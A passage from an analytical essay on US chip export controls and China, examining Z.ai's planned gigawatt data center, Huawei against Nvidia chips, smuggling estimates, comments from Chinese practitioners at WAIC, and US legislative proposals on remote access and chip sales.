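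Low performance per watt may also hurt Z.ai less than it would hurt an American company. Gordon notes that power is cheaper in China than in many parts of the US, and McGuire counts electricity generation among the areas where China matches or beats the US. If Z.ai can get a second gigawatt more easily than another 100,000 chips, poor efficiency isn't its main problem. Chips are the scarcer input, and Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC's most advanced stable process was already running at more than 93% of capacity.

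Service shortages, such as Z.ai's in February and Moonshot's after the release of Kimi K3, are also consistent with limited access to computing. McGuire says DeepSeek has repeatedly called such access its biggest constraint.

A popular new model can overload any company's servers, though, and McGuire himself writes that Nvidia can barely meet American demand. Z.ai's own shortage had eased by September. The shortages show that Chinese developers wanted more chips than they had, but not how much of the shortfall the controls caused.

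### Nvidia chips that reach China anyway

Comparing Huawei with Nvidia understates how much computing China has, because Chinese companies also use Nvidia's chips. Harithas projected that China would have about 4.6 million AI chips at the end of 2025, compared with 14.3 million in the US. About 2.7 million of China's chips were versions that American companies had modified to comply with the export rules. His total left out smuggled chips.

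*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Even if they were all H100s, there would be roughly 0.9 to 1.2 million of them, depending on whether the 1.5 gigawatts includes cooling, with about twice the computing capacity of a full Z.ai site. If the estimate is right, smuggling is much stronger evidence that the controls are failing than anything Bloomberg reported about Z.ai.

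Part of the evidence comes from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. This is mainly because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it first shipped them, so a server that travels through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. Ordinary servers also cross borders this way legally, but the shipments from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged about $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, a typical price for a machine full of advanced AI chips.

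Nanos and colleagues estimate the visible trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. If a server with eight of Nvidia's Blackwell chips costs $400,000, that would be about 220,000 chips, drawing around 460 megawatts. The public figures therefore account for less than a third of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest of the estimate depends on Nanos and colleagues' private data and on their belief that even more chips reach China through the US.

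Both critics and defenders of the controls can cite smuggling as evidence. To critics, it means that the controls reduce American companies' sales without keeping the chips out of China. Defenders can answer that the government has never enforced the rules properly. RAND lists several examples, including the government's long delay before restricting high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. News of the plan had leaked that July, and Chinese companies used the time to stockpile enough memory for several years.

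### What Chinese AI staff said in Shanghai

The World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) opened in Shanghai on 17 July, three days before the July report. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Asia Society, 2026), Graylin, Triolo and colleagues describe what people from Chinese AI companies told them there.

Practitioners repeatedly said that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the best foreign ones. One called them "less than H100". They said that training frontier models still depended largely on Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, which they accessed through partners outside China. Adapting models to Chinese chips also took much of their engineers' time. Yet Graylin thought the shortage had become "a managed condition rather than a crisis".

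Export controls and the Entity List had replaced tariffs as the main complaint. The most common request was for the US to take companies off its lists, which the Chinese side presented as a way for Washington to show goodwill while giving up little. Alibaba and Tencent were lobbying against designations they considered unjustified. Huawei wasn't asking for removal because it had accepted that its listing was permanent. Several people also argued that labs with too few chips would cut back on safety testing.

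These people had reasons to slant their answers. Someone who wants the controls lifted may say that they don't work or that they do serious harm, and the visitors heard both claims. The admission that Huawei's chips were well behind seems the most reliable of their statements, since it reflected badly on a leading Chinese company at a conference meant to promote Chinese AI.

Graylin concludes that the policy is "working narrowly while losing ground more broadly". The controls do hinder work at the frontier, but Chinese companies have built their businesses around the shortage, so each further restriction achieves less. Critics he describes add that the workarounds may be permanent, whereas a future US government could relax the controls.

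### What would have happened without the controls

China's drive for self-sufficiency in AI chips began before the US restricted Nvidia's in October 2022, though earlier American sanctions had already strengthened it. Blablová and Rahman note that a national plan from 2017 named hardware as one of China's weaknesses in AI. After US sanctions hit the Chinese telecom company ZTE in 2018, Xi Jinping told leading scientists that China could not obtain, buy or beg for core technologies. Huawei launched its first Ascend chip that year, according to Hugging Face.

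The plan lacked customers. Before the controls, Nvidia supplied about 90% of China's AI computing. Blablová and Rahman looked at 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that developers had trained more than 90% of them on Western hardware. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips, iFlytek's Spark 3.5, didn't appear until January 2024. Without the controls, Z.ai would probably have bought Nvidia chips, and Huawei would have had less money and fewer users to help it fix its software.

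Z.ai would also have had about two and a half times as much computing power from the same electricity with chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2. The controls have probably made Z.ai weaker and Huawei stronger than they would otherwise have been, and which effect matters more depends on how far ahead one looks.

Chinese policy, as well as US export controls, now holds down Nvidia's sales in China. Mueller points out that the Chinese government has discouraged companies from buying Nvidia chips and started a $47 billion semiconductor fund in 2024. These policies support his view that China is serious about replacing American suppliers, but they weaken Huang's claim that the US could win the market back. If Beijing keeps reserving customers for Huawei, lifting the controls would restore only some of Nvidia's sales.

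### What one data center can prove

A new data center doesn't increase the number of chips China makes. Every chip that Z.ai gets from Huawei is one that another Chinese company can't use. For anyone who judges the controls by China's total computing power, how many chips Huawei makes matters far more than which company gets them.

Harithas argues that the total is the wrong measure because China needs only one lab with enough computing to match the Americans, much as a country can deter a rival that has more nuclear weapons. A large site controlled by one developer is what he would look for. He predicted that China would gather its chips into clusters of 100,000 or more and might hide them in places that already use a lot of power, such as aluminium smelters.

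Z.ai's site would be important evidence that export controls are failing if it were full of chips and those chips could work together on one job, but Bloomberg's source claimed neither.

Triolo also doubted that Z.ai would run very large systems, such as a whole Atlas 950 supernode, by itself. He thought it more likely to rent computing from Huawei or state-backed clouds. If he is right, someone else may own most of the gigawatt of capacity, with Z.ai as the main tenant. Z.ai would still have a lot of computing, but The Next Web would be wrong to describe it as "betting on owning the hardware".

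### Strong models on scarce chips

GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are the most commonly cited evidence that the computing gap matters less than American officials assumed. Gordon reports that K3 came close to matching Anthropic's Fable 5 at least six months earlier than Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had expected a Chinese lab to get that far.

But K3 is poor evidence about Chinese chips. Triolo writes that Moonshot has allegedly used Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia, and he expects the company to keep its main pre-training on Nvidia chips for as long as it can. He says Z.ai trained "a version of GLM-5.2" on Ascends, which leaves it unclear whether they were used for pre-training. Gaps in the controls may have contributed as much to the success of these models as Chinese hardware did.

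K3 shows how far good design can reduce the need for computing. It has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion for each token. Cunningham estimates that its pre-training took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, assuming it was trained on as much text as LongCat 2.0. That is about a quarter of the 10²⁶ operations above which a 2023 American executive order required companies to report training runs.

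RAND offered an explanation for strong Chinese models before either of these models came out. It compared computing to factory equipment. A company with one production line can still make an excellent product, but it can't make many kinds or sell them to everyone. Similarly, a country with a tenth of America's computing can put enough of it into a few training runs to produce strong models, but it would have less left for experiments, other developers and serving users around the world.

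The prediction about users has been less accurate than the one about training. In one week of July, Chinese models processed 57% of the tokens that American firms used through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. A million tokens of output cost $4.40 with GLM-5.2 and $50 with Fable. Gordon suggests the controls may have helped keep prices low by forcing Chinese labs to use their chips efficiently, though he says the labs also accept thin profits to win customers.

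Chinese models with open weights can spread without much Chinese computing. Anyone can run GLM-5.2, so an American cloud company can serve it on Nvidia chips in the US. Airbnb, for example, says it uses a limited number of Chinese models through American providers. Z.ai can gain influence this way without owning the chips, but it needs its own or rented computing to earn money from its API. The export controls therefore limit its API business more than the spread of its models.

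### What each side wants to change

John Moolenaar and Brian Mast, who chair the US House committees on China and on foreign affairs, called for export control legislation before the end of 2026, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). They say even Huang accepted the need for strong licensing rules and efforts to fight smuggling. The Senate is considering the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would write tighter limits on chip exports into law.

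Some supporters of the controls want to focus on what Chinese factories need. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June that restrictions on chipmaking equipment were crucial to keeping America's lead. Amodei opposes selling China either powerful chips or the machines to make them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). He also has a commercial interest, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

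Tighter rules on foreign memory may come too late to do much, because most of the foreign memory Huawei still uses is already in China. Restricting the equipment CXMT needs to expand would probably do more.

The usual reply is that such restrictions only delay China's progress. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi in February 2025 that he was leading more than 2,000 companies working to make China over 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028. Chinese contacts at WAIC were less optimistic about the hardest part, extreme ultraviolet lithography, which the most advanced chip factories use. They thought China was roughly five years from having usable machines for it.

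Other proposals concern renting access to chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't import chips. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed on 12 January 2026, would let the Commerce Department regulate foreign customers' use of controlled chips over the internet, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the bill but says the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

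The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that industry groups and foreign governments are wary of giving Washington such broad power over an international service. Mueller objects that controls on computing can work only if they spread to more and more of the digital economy. The November rule on data centers abroad is an example of that spread and already seems to be having an effect. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data center owners with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. They add that a Chinese company can still legally build a data center in the US and use it from abroad.

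If the rule succeeds, more Chinese developers will need Chinese chips, which is what Huang warns about. But Huawei won't be able to supply them all for several years, so the shortage would probably get worse at first. Z.ai would be better placed than most if it had already reserved chips for the gigawatt site.

Huang proposes selling more Nvidia chips to China, within limits set for national security. McGuire replies that three million H200s would have given China more computing power in 2026 than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Sales fell far short of three million before Nvidia stopped shipping the chips, so there was little chance to see the benefits Huang promised or the damage McGuire feared.

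More H200 sales wouldn't help Z.ai while it is on the Entity List. Graylin suggests that the US could conditionally remove a few non-sensitive companies from its lists as a trial, and put them back if they broke the conditions. Sceptics answer that this would give China real capability in return for goodwill. Z.ai would be a difficult first candidate because the US listed it for allegedly helping to modernize China's military, and supporters of the trial would have to explain why that no longer mattered.
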